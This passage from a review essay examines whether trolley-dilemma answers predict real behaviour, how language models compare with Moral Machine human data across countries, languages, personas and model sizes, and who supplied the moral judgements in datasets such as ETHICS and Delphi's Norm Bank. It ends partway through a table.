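Testing whether answers match behaviour is harder, because researchers cannot stage a real trolley case. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) used mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students rated ten hypothetical dilemmas and completed personality questionnaires online. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came individually to a laboratory with two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other one. An experimenter said the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock after 20 seconds unless the student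 pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, and the researchers told the students so immediately afterwards.

The students' hypothetical ratings did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button (the odds ratio was 1.35, where 1 means no relationship). Neither did psychopathy, empathy, enjoyment of difficult thinking or any other trait the researchers measured. But students who had rated sacrifice as more appropriate doubted their decision less, felt less uncomfortable and, if they pressed the button, did so sooner.

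Another 83 students only imagined the cages. In this group, the hypothetical ratings did predict what students said they would do, with an odds ratio of 2.14. The deontological choice was also more common, as 34% said they would let the five mice receive the shock, compared with 16% of the students who faced real mice. Many students in the laboratory suspected a trick, and on average they were 55% certain that no shock would come. But the results were similar when the researchers excluded the 12 who were completely certain.

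Two problems weaken the experiment's evidence that hypothetical answers predict only other hypothetical answers. First, two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, pointed out that even when one relationship is statistically significant and another is not, the difference between them may not be significant. They found no significant difference here. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said their experiment had been too small to test the difference. Second, one group imagined the mice immediately after rating the dilemmas, while the other had to wait a week or two, long enough for some people to change their minds about the dilemmas.

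Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, also questioned whether the ratings had failed to predict behaviour. Students had rated both options in every hypothetical dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure each student's preference. This difference fell just short of significantly predicting the real choice (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077), and the Bayes factor was almost exactly 1, which favours neither a relationship nor its absence. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction discards information and assumes that both ratings matter equally. They also calculated that their experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one for imagined mice. A relationship that strong is therefore unlikely, but a weaker one remains possible.

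### Shocks to people and losses of money

Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes a later version that used people and real shocks. Two weeks after answering hypothetical dilemmas, participants met three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful shock unless the participant walked over to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder.

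*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports the results of two such studies, with 794 participants in total. Hypothetical answers predicted real choices "moderately" according to the abstract, while Bostyn describes the connection as "very modest". Neither physical proximity to the recipients nor the recipients' gender significantly affected the choices, whereas Moral Machine visitors tended to spare women. Both results can be right, because a preference about who should die need not extend to who should receive a brief shock.

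Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of people repeating their choice, because that many could do so by chance. If 80% chose to shock the single person in each round and the two decisions were unrelated, 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, would make the same choice twice.

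People who switched may have been consistent, since some of the recipients had already suffered by the second round. A dataset that recorded only the first choice would miss the principle of taking turns. Some participants gave other reasons that are neither utilitarian nor deontological, for example that pain is easier to bear in company. One said that fate had decided who sat where and that they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. Chinese and British participants had given similar reasons for refusing to pull the lever.

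Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of shocks. In 15 scenarios, 301 people decided whether a trolley should destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses on a main track or those on a side track. Dickinson randomly selected some of the decisions to count. Everyone had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller number of deaths were more likely to minimise losses in every scenario. Those who had let the greater harm happen by doing nothing were more likely to do so again. This relationship lasted for years, which suggests that people have enduring tendencies even though their answers to particular questions waver.

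However, traits such as psychopathy and sadism, which had predicted harmful choices in the hypothetical dilemmas, did not predict more of them when money was at stake. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to minimise real losses consistently, although they had been less likely to choose the fewest deaths consistently in the hypothetical dilemmas. The stakes were low, and most participants minimised losses throughout, so the results may not apply to more serious harm.

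Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and hypothetical choices before the mouse experiment. Their work includes the study with the orphanage meals, which is the best indication of whether a cultural difference extends to behaviour. The gap between British and Chinese participants was wider when meals were at stake than in the written case about workmen, but the different stories could explain this rather than the real stakes. Bostyn and Roets also object that taking away a donated meal is not the same as inflicting harm, because the children gained meals overall.

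### Scarce ventilators

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to consider how to choose between patients. Surveys about ventilators record what people say rather than what they do, but respondents were judging a shortage that might affect them or their families. In the ventilator experiment that Daley and colleagues describe, the age gap ran in the same direction as in most studies of invented emergencies.

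The British triage survey partly matches the Moral Machine, since most respondents favoured the younger patient unless the two patients were almost the same age. The Moral Machine could not have shown this exception because its characters were only children, adults or elderly people. Comparing countries would require asking people in each country the same ventilator questions.

Boerstler and colleagues cite Johnston and colleagues, who proposed asking people to choose between pairs of options to learn how they would allocate health care in such a crisis. The kidney experiments suggest that such surveys should repeat the hardest comparisons on another day and let people say they have no preference. Boerstler and colleagues go further and argue that policies on matters this important should not be based on surveys that never check whether answers change.

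### The case for simplified dilemmas

Plunkett and Greene argue that critics misunderstand the purpose of trolley cases. They compare the cases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The illusion is a poor eye test, but it reveals something about how nearly everyone sees. They say the contrast between Switch and Footbridge likewise reveals two processes in the same person: a weighing of harms and benefits, and an emotional reaction to the push. The contrast would be informative even if everyone gave the same pair of answers. People with damage to a brain region involved in emotion accept sacrifice more readily in cases like Footbridge, as the two-process theory predicts.

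This is a good defence of the dilemmas as laboratory instruments, but it offers less support for comparing countries or age groups, because those comparisons depend on differences between people. Plunkett and Greene accept that dilemmas can also measure such differences, especially with process dissociation, but consider this a secondary use. Bostyn and Roets see value in both uses.

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) offer another defence, which Bostyn and Roets summarise. Few people ever face a trolley-like emergency, but everyone judges those who do, so what people consider right is worth knowing even if they would act differently. Records of such judgements may be enough for a chatbot that discusses ethics, but a developer who wants to predict what doctors or drivers will do needs records of their behaviour.

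Critics also doubt that a few stark cases can represent moral life. In *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, Conway counts the case of a doctor who turns away one demanding patient to treat several others as a sacrificial dilemma. The philosopher Guy Kahane replies that the dilemmas people care about go far beyond trolley-style ones. In *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, Vives and Caspar (2025) warn against building sweeping theories on a single experimental setup, using Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as their example.

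These objections do the least to weaken the finding that the three trolley cases fall in the same order in 42 countries, because random changes of mind would blur that order rather than produce it. Unstable answers are also no reason to think that researchers have exaggerated the differences between groups in what people call acceptable, unless some groups are less stable than others. But a single answer to a hard case is weak evidence of a person's settled view, and people in countries where approval of a sacrifice is more common may not be more likely to carry it out.

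## Tests of language models against human answers by country, language and age

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether language models reproduce the differences between groups of people in how they judge moral dilemmas. Researchers can put the same dilemma to a model thousands of times, translate it into Swahili, or tell the model to answer as a Brazilian pensioner. Most teams compare the models' answers with those from the Moral Machine because it has figures for 130 countries. The models usually shared the broadest human preferences, such as saving more lives, but reproduced differences between countries poorly. When told to answer as a member of a group, they often exaggerated how much that group differs from others. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some from 2022, so newer ones may behave differently.

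### Turning the Moral Machine into a test

Kazuhiro Takemoto started this line of work in 2024 with *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, describe his method. A program writes out dilemmas with the same attributes as those on the website. In one, a car with failed brakes can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The model must reply with only "Case 1" or "Case 2". The program discards replies that choose neither and calculates the model's nine AMCEs (how much each attribute changes a character's chance of being spared), as Awad and colleagues did for people.

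Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 model, all from 2023. Most favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. All except Llama 2 also favoured large characters over fit ones, which people do not. Oh and Demberg repeated the test on Llama 2 and got almost the same results. Llama 2 favoured older characters, men, passengers, people crossing illegally and swerving. People have the opposite preference on these five of the nine attributes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a different summary of the 2024 findings, in which larger models come close to the human average but have exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences.

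Researchers usually reduce the comparison to a single distance. If m is the model's AMCE on an attribute and h is the human one, then

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A distance of 0 is a perfect match. If a distance of 0.9 is spread evenly over the nine attributes, each AMCE differs by 0.3, so the model spares the group in question 15 percentage points more or less often than people do.

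### Firm answers and human percentages

The distance heavily penalises a model for always giving the same answer. People on the Moral Machine spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. A model that always spares the younger group is off by 25.5 points, which is slightly worse than the 24.5 points for a model that has no preference and flips a coin. The penalty grows when people are more evenly divided. If 55% of people would save the women, a model that always saves them is off by 45 points, while a model that flips a coin is off by 5.

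Whether the penalty is fair depends on what the model is used for. The 74.5% describes a population, and any one respondent might answer as consistently as the model if asked a thousand times. A model should reproduce the split if it stands in for a survey sample, but a model that controls a car does not need to, because sparing the older group at random a quarter of the time would not make it more humane.

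A setting called temperature also affects how firm a model's answers look, because it controls how often the software picks a less probable reply. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so a model that gives a 60% probability to saving the boy and 40% to saving the elderly man will save the boy every time that dilemma is posed.

A model that chose at random is a useful benchmark for the published distances. Its AMCE would be 0 for every preference, whereas the human AMCEs for species, number of lives and age are each about 0.5 or more. Its distance from people would therefore be at least √(3 × 0.49²), or 0.85, and somewhat more with the six weaker preferences included.

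### Larger models are closer to the average

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) ran the test on 75 model configurations, about 95% of them released in 2024 or 2025. The models had from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas, but models that reason at length before answering judged 5,000 because they are slow.

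The distance fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounts for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), and small models of similar size differed from one another more than large ones did.

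Models that reasoned at length gave answers closer to people's, but mainly if the models were small. The table applies Takemoto's fitted equations to four model sizes, using the simplest equation for the distance from human answers and the fullest for the effect of reasoning.

| Parameters | Fitted distance from people | Change in distance with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 | −30% |
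| 10 billion | 1.1 | −20% |
| 100 billion | 0.9 | −9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.7 | About none |

The answers of a typical model with a billion parameters are probably further from people's answers than coin flips would be. A typical model with a trillion parameters still differs from people by about 12 percentage points per attribute. Takemoto found that release date made no difference after accounting for size and model family, but nearly all of the models came out within two years, which is a short time for detecting a trend. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are also estimates, because their developers do not publish them.

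Takemoto compares the models with one worldwide average of volunteers' answers. Takemoto notes that the Moral Machine's data come mostly from Western countries and that the results could differ for particular cultures. A model could move closer to the worldwide average while giving the same answers for Japan as for the United States.

### Labels and wording

Oh and Demberg found that the 2024 program did not distribute the attributes evenly between the two labels when it generated dilemmas. If "Case 2" is the answer that spares the younger group in 60% of age dilemmas, a model that always answers "Case 2" will spare the younger group 60% of the time and get an AMCE of 0.2 without any preference about age. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set, some models no longer had significant preferences on several attributes and seemed to be choosing at random.

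Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" also changed the models' decisions, often reversing them. Small changes to the prompt that kept its meaning could shift the preferences of every model Oh and Demberg tested. The same models were accurate under different wordings when a scenario involved no conflict of values, so they had not simply failed to understand the task. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld.

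This is a strong objection to the results for Llama 2 and its contemporaries. It may also apply to the scaling study, because Takemoto generated the new dilemmas by the 2024 method. If labels affect larger models' answers less, those answers would get closer to people's as model size increased, even if the models' preferences became no more human. Testing models of every size on a balanced set of dilemmas would show how much of the trend remains.

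### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Unlike these tests, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with those of people in particular countries, using a set of dilemmas called MultiTP. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English, covering six of the Moral Machine's attributes: species, gender, fitness, social status, age and number of lives. They used Google Translate to translate these into 107 languages and presented each dilemma twice, with the two groups in opposite order, for a total of 98,440 prompts (460 × 107 × 2).

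Jin and colleagues tested 19 models released between 2022 and 2024, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1. Models trained for safety often refuse to choose who should die, so each prompt ended with the beginning of an answer, saying that the car "should save", for the model to finish. This reduced refusals but did not eliminate them. The models usually gave a clear answer when choosing between species or between larger and smaller groups, but avoided choosing between men and women.

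For each of six attributes, the researchers recorded the share of dilemmas in which the model spared the group that people generally prefer. Their misalignment score is the distance between the model's six shares and the human ones, and runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Because the human answers are sorted by country and the model's by language, the researchers scored a country with several languages by averaging the scores for those languages, weighted by number of speakers. If 60% of a country speaks a language in which the model scores 0.5 and 40% speaks one in which it scores 0.8, the country's score is 0.62. The worldwide score is also an average across languages, weighted by number of speakers.

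Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6 worldwide. A score of 0.6 is an average gap of about 24 percentage points per attribute. Even the best models therefore agreed only weakly with human answers, and the agreement looks weaker when compared with random choice. A gap between two shares is half the gap between the corresponding AMCEs, so if the human shares match the published AMCEs, a model that chose at random would score about 0.42 on the three strongest preferences alone and somewhat more on all six. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish.

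Showing each dilemma in both orders prevents a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a moral preference. But a model with that habit ends up at 50% on every attribute, the same as choosing at random, and so gets one of the better scores. This effect cannot fully explain the results of Llama 3.1 70B, which in most languages always favoured humans over pets, but it could inflate the scores of smaller models.

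GPT-4o Mini, from July 2024, had the worst score, mainly because its answers were nearly always the same. For example, it spared humans over pets 100% of the time. Across all the models, misalignment correlated most strongly with the preference about gender (0.87). A penalty for firm answers would produce this result, because people only weakly prefer to spare women, so a model that always spares them is far from the human figure.

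Most models gave noticeably different answers in different languages, but the differences do not resemble those between the Moral Machine's country clusters. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by Llama 3.1 70B's answers. English, Finnish and Chinese fell into one group, and German, Italian and Ukrainian into another, whereas the Moral Machine put the United States and Germany in one cluster and China in a different one. In the third group, which included Georgian and Filipino, the model chose to save animals more often. In the fourth, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it showed almost no preference between fit and unfit characters.

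The models also did not generally do worse in less widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Training data may still make a difference, because the number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text in a language a model has learned from.

The researchers tested sensitivity to wording by giving Llama 3 8B and 70B five versions of each prompt in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed for 76% of the dilemmas, compared with 37.5% expected from random answers. The models' answers to any two versions differed about a fifth of the time. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments changed their answers about as often, but only on pairs of patients chosen to divide opinion. MultiTP includes many easier choices, such as whether to save humans or dogs.

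Using a language to represent a country creates errors that no model could avoid, because the same answers in Spanish have to represent both Spain and Mexico. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that separate dialects would help, but that translation tools do not yet offer them.

A model could score well in every country without capturing the differences between countries. For example, a model that spared the younger group 75% of the time in every language would be within about 5 points of the human figure in most countries.

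### Whether models rank countries correctly

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether a model favours the young more in countries where people favour them more. Their June 2026 audit covers four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), none newer than early 2025. It pairs the United States, China, Japan and Mexico with their main languages.

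In each of the nine dilemmas, three each for care, education and public services, a robot must decide whom to help first. The choice is between a larger and a smaller group, a younger and an older person, or a person of higher status and one of lower status. In one dilemma, a robot at a laboratory accident has one respirator for a younger and an older student, either of whom may suffer lung damage. In another, a robot companion can comfort a distressed child or a distressed grandparent. Each model answered each dilemma 100 times per country under four kinds of prompt, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

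Ng and Kasneci scored the agreement with Kendall's τ, which uses only the order of the countries. They take two countries at a time. The pair is concordant if the country with the stronger human preference also gets the stronger preference from the model, discordant if the order is reversed, and tied if the model treats both the same. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and a τ of −1 means that every pair is reversed. In an invented example with four countries, people favour the young most strongly in A, then B, C and D. A model chooses the younger person 90% of the time in A, 80% in B, 80% in C and 85% in D. Of the six pairs, three are in the right order (A above B, C and D), two are reversed (D above B and C) and one is tied (B and C), so τ is (3 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.17.

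The audit contained 864 such pairs. The overall τ was 0.086, which means concordant pairs outnumbered discordant ones by only about 74. Mistral Large had the highest τ, at 0.315. The other three models were close to zero: 0.069 for Gemini, 0.009 for GPT-4o and −0.051 for DeepSeek R1.

Many pairs were tied because the models gave the same answer all 100 times in 52% of the combinations of model, story, prompt and country. GPT-4o nearly always helped the larger group, so its answers could not reflect how much stronger this preference is in the United States than in Japan, where it is the weakest of the 117 countries with published scores.

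The models disagreed with one another most on the age dilemmas. In 85% of cases, Mistral Large placed a country correctly relative to the other three countries more often than not. The figure was 38% for DeepSeek R1 and 27% for both GPT-4o and Gemini. The story could also matter more than the country. In Chinese, the models mostly favoured the younger person in the care story and the older one in the public-service story, where a young unemployed adult and an older adult with chronic needs both wanted help with a welfare claim. This may not be an error, because people might also judge the two stories differently.

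Telling a model which country it was in made no overall difference (τ stayed at 0.051), and also telling it to reason step by step lowered τ to −0.079. Takemoto found that reasoning brought models closer to the worldwide average, so it may move them toward a common answer without helping them tell countries apart. Adding examples of each country's tendencies raised τ to 0.319. Ng and Kasneci wrote those examples to match the Moral Machine scores they used to mark the answers, so the improvement partly shows that models can follow a hint.

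Ng and Kasneci report that the models were nearly twice as well calibrated for English and Spanish as for Chinese and Japanese. That finding depends on their definition of calibration, which requires a model to rank the country correctly and also to choose the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time. On ranking alone, the success rates are 39% for English, 40% for Spanish, 37% for Chinese and 44% for Japanese. The models ranked the Asian countries about as well as the others, but more often reversed those countries' weaker preferences.

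The audit has two larger weaknesses. First, its human scores come from dilemmas about who should die, and people may rank differently when the question is who gets help first. Ng and Kasneci assume the scores apply to both questions, but say they cannot verify this. Second, they always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side first, so a model's habit of choosing the first option could affect the results. They tested for this by subtracting 5 or 10 points from every result. No countries changed places, but subtracting the same amount from every country could hardly change their order. The test would not detect a habit that was stronger in English than in Japanese.

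### Telling a model who it is

Developers can also try to reproduce group differences with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person of a given age, country or gender. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave seven pairs of opposite personas, such as a man and a woman, or a conservative and a progressive, to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For each pair, they compared the distance between the two personas' AMCEs with the distance between the corresponding groups of human respondents.

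The models' answers generally differed more between personas than people's answers differed between the corresponding groups. Politics had the largest effect. Conservative and progressive respondents gave similar answers, but GPT-4o's answers under the two personas were 0.48 apart. Its progressive persona favoured people of lower status, the opposite of the human preference, whereas no human group reversed any of the nine preferences. About a fifth of the preferences that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed under personas were the opposite of the human ones.

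Some of these distances are partly noise. Llama 2 gave a usable answer to 93% of the dilemmas without a persona but to only 6% when told that it was very religious. That left about 600 usable answers, or about 100 for each of the six main attributes. With so few answers, chance alone could produce a distance of about 0.25 between the religious and non-religious personas. GPT-4o answered nearly all the dilemmas, and the same calculation gives a chance distance of about 0.09, far below the 0.48 for politics.

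The age and culture personas are also crude. The "younger" persona was 18 to 21 and the "older" one 32 to 75, matching the youngest and oldest quarters of the Moral Machine's survey-takers. If Kim and colleagues drew the ages evenly, the average older persona was in its fifties, while most of the matching human group were probably younger than that. The "Western" persona could be Brazilian, although the Moral Machine put Latin America in its Southern cluster. GPT-4o's answers were closer to those of Eastern respondents when it played an Eastern persona (0.72) than to those of Western respondents when it played a Western one (0.84), so a simple bias toward the West does not explain its errors.

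In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (2025), Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues put the three trolley cases (Switch, Loop and Footbridge) to three small models from 2024. They had the models answer as personas that combined 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders, then compared the results with human answers from the trolley section of the Moral Machine website. The table shows how often people and models accepted the sacrifice, averaged over the three cases.

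| Nationality | People | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 74% | 83% | 83% | 65% |
| Brazilian | 70% | 91% | 77% | 42% |
| French | 73% | 54% | 88% | 32% |
| German | 70% | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| Russian | 67% | 88% | 80% | 66% |
| Spanish | 71% | 83% | 67% | 39% |

Acceptance varied between nationalities by 7 percentage points among people and by 21 to 38 points in the three models. The direction of the exaggeration also differed between models, with the French persona the most accepting of the six in Llama and the least accepting in the other two.

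The age personas were no more reliable. Among people, acceptance was 72% at ages 18 to 20 and 64% at ages 72 to 89, in line with most studies of older adults. With Qwen, it was 64% for the youngest personas and 46% for the oldest, a difference in the same direction but more than twice as large. Ministral's answers showed no clear trend with age.

Ministral accepted the sacrifice more often when answering as a man than as a woman for every nationality, as most studies would predict. But among the respondents it was supposed to imitate, women were slightly more accepting than men in five of the six countries.

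Hatemo and colleagues told the model to take on "all the typical stereotypes" of the persona, which encouraged exaggeration. They also used six languages, apparently matched to nationality, so the persona and the language changed together. The French text they print as an example of Switch actually describes pushing a large man off a footbridge. This may be only a misprint, but if they used that text in the experiment, the French figures for Switch are wrong.

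In Arutyunova and colleagues' data, culture, gender and age group together explained only about a tenth of the variation in people's judgements. A persona that changes a model's answers dramatically therefore exaggerates the influence of these traits, and large shifts should arouse suspicion whatever the prompt.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

A model may answer differently in Chinese because it interprets the Chinese story differently or because it reasons differently in Chinese. Most tests change the language of the story and the language of the reasoning together, but *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) changed them separately. The study gave nine models, including the 2025 versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, the same stories in English and Chinese and told them to write out their reasoning in English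 or Chinese. The stories were everyday conflicts from an English-language Reddit forum and a Chinese dataset, and the models had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong.

Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The models were usually more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. The effect was over 20 points for Ernie, a Chinese model, and under 3 for Claude. The reasoning language changed how harshly the models judged, but they ranked considerations such as harm and loyalty in much the same order.

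Translation affects many verdicts even where the effect does not show up in a national average, because these averages count only the net change. If 20 of 100 verdicts change, the overall share moves by 10 points when 15 become more lenient and 5 harsher, but it does not move when the changes split evenly. On the Reddit stories, most models changed individual verdicts about as often when the language of the story changed as when the language of the reasoning did. On the Chinese stories, four of the nine models were clearly more sensitive to the language of the story.

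The separation is also imperfect. One instruction told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese, so it set a persona as well as a language. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, so some of the leniency may come from shorter reasoning. Some models also kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for life-or-death dilemmas or for other pairs of languages.

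*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covered more languages. It translated two English-language sets of moral questions, neither about life-or-death emergencies, into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu, and tested seven open models from 2024 and early 2025. The models did best in English and were least consistent in Hindi and Urdu. In MultiTP, by contrast, models did about as well in less widely spoken languages as in others, but the tasks differed. MultiTP asked models to finish a sentence, whereas Farid and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in a set format, which some models could not reliably produce in Hindi or Urdu.

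Farid and colleagues also had no human answers in the five other languages and marked every model against the original English answer key. A low score in Urdu could mean that the model misunderstood the question, or that it gave an answer many Urdu speakers would share.

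## Audits of who supplies the moral judgements in training data

Training a model on the differences between groups requires answers from each group and a record of who gave them. Several teams have checked whether published datasets provide both. The early collections of moral judgements contain almost no information about individual raters. Some newer datasets record raters' ages and countries, but those raters were asked whether texts or images were offensive or unsafe, not about life-or-death dilemmas.

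### ETHICS and the Commonsense Norm Bank

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether models know common moral judgements. They collected the examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, mostly through Mechanical Turk. They report on the dataset's information sheet that it does not identify groups such as ages or genders, so researchers cannot use it to compare older raters with younger ones.

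The team also removed most of the disagreement. For three of the five parts of ETHICS, five workers relabelled each example, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. They avoided topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For longer stories, taken from a Reddit forum, they required 95% agreement among at least 100 votes. These filters are sensible for a test that needs right answers, but they discard the cases on which groups are most likely to differ.

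To check for cultural differences, ten raters in India judged each of the short everyday scenarios, and their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. The match is weak evidence of shared morality, because the scenarios had already passed the filter and a majority verdict doesn't show how many raters disagreed. Even if a fifth of Indian raters rejected the label on each scenario, the majority of ten raters drawn at random would still match it about 98% of the time.

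A year later, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that labels described acts as good, bad or neutral. It was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the model, the judgements came from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS, and the crowdworkers' labels were kept unchanged. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises the Delphi team for calling its data diverse without giving any demographic information about the workers. Without that information, a developer would also find it hard to comply with a legal duty to use representative data.

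In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) looked for information about who had supplied the moral judgements in the source datasets. For some datasets, they found little more than that the raters worked on Mechanical Turk. The raters described in the others were typical of the site's American workers, who are younger, better educated, poorer and more often white than the US population.

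Fraser and colleagues then gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They concluded that its answers resemble those of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. For example, Delphi put individual autonomy ahead of community and religion, as younger Americans tend to. But the researchers had no individual raters' answers to compare with Delphi's, so they relied on earlier studies of such groups. Delphi also approved of pulling the switch in the trolley dilemma and disapproved of pushing the large man, but this does not help to identify the raters, because people in all 42 countries of the trolley study also accepted the switch more readily than the push.

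### Do the labels fit younger people better?

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels in Social Chemistry, one of the Norm Bank's sources, directly with volunteers' judgements. On LabintheWild, a website for online experiments, 612 volunteers judged the acceptability of 300 actions from the dataset. The researchers averaged each demographic group's judgements of each action and correlated these averages with the original labels. The correlation was 0.74 for volunteers in their twenties, 0.64 for those in their sixties and 0.56 for those in their seventies. The researchers concluded that the dataset best matches the judgements of younger people, Westerners and college-educated people.

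These figures don't show that the labels fit older people worse, because the age groups supplied very different numbers of judgements. People in their twenties supplied 4,066, or about 14 per action, while people in their sixties supplied 204, less than one per action. An average of 14 judgements contains less random variation than a single judgement, so it tends to correlate more strongly with the labels. A rough calculation, based on how much the younger volunteers agreed with one another, suggests that a single volunteer in their twenties per action would have given a correlation of about 0.53. The same calculation predicts 0.65 for people in their thirties, who supplied about three judgements per action, and the actual figure was 0.66.

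Most of Social Chemistry's raters were in their thirties, but that age group did not have the highest correlation with the labels, so the labels do not simply match the raters' age. The raters were also mostly white, college-educated American women. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers do not represent the world's population, because volunteers needed internet access and an interest in taking part.

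### Judgements of offence in 21 countries

Developers also need judgements about which texts and images an AI system should not produce. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language social media comments from a set of 4,554, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Unlike in ETHICS, the researchers chose half of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

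Average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and East Asia (including Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries, on a scale from 0 to 4. The regional differences remained after the researchers adjusted separately for age, gender and socioeconomic status. Giving raters a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences but did not remove them. Chinese raters marked unusually few comments as offensive, but this does not show whether they would sacrifice one person to save five.

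Davani and colleagues compared their results with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores matched majority opinion best in Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst in Oceania and East Asia, so existing labels did not always represent Western raters best. Davani and colleagues suggest that this may be because the industry relies on workers from poorer countries to label data.

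Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in offence ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Arutyunova and colleagues likewise found that most of the variation in judgements of sacrificial dilemmas was within groups. The 39.5% includes anything particular to a rater, such as a habit of choosing high numbers, so it does not measure moral values alone.

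To test the role of moral values, the researchers gave everyone a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of them, care for others and purity, helped to explain the regional differences. The researchers then split each person's care score into their country's average and their difference from that average. People who scored one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a clear but small effect. The researchers conclude that individual moral concerns matter more than country averages.

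The comparison does not fully support the claim that individuals matter more than countries. A one-point higher country average was associated with ratings 0.27 points higher, nearly twice the individual effect. That estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), because 21 countries provide little information about the effect of a country average. It is compatible with anything from no effect to one about four times as large as the individual effect. The breakdown of variation is better evidence for the claim, although it does not show how much of the variation between individuals reflects moral differences.

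### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

Few safety datasets record enough about their raters for this kind of analysis. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched major AI conferences and the citations of well-known papers for safety datasets that state both where raters come from and characteristics such as age and gender. Eight of the 1,062 search results qualified. Many of the results may not have been safety datasets, so the numbers don't show what proportion of safety datasets record location. None of the eight balanced its raters by culture, age, gender and ethnicity together.

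The table gives the number of raters left after the researchers' exclusions. The oldest group is people aged 50 or over in D3, the dataset from the study of offensiveness, and roughly 55 or over in the other datasets.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Countries | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
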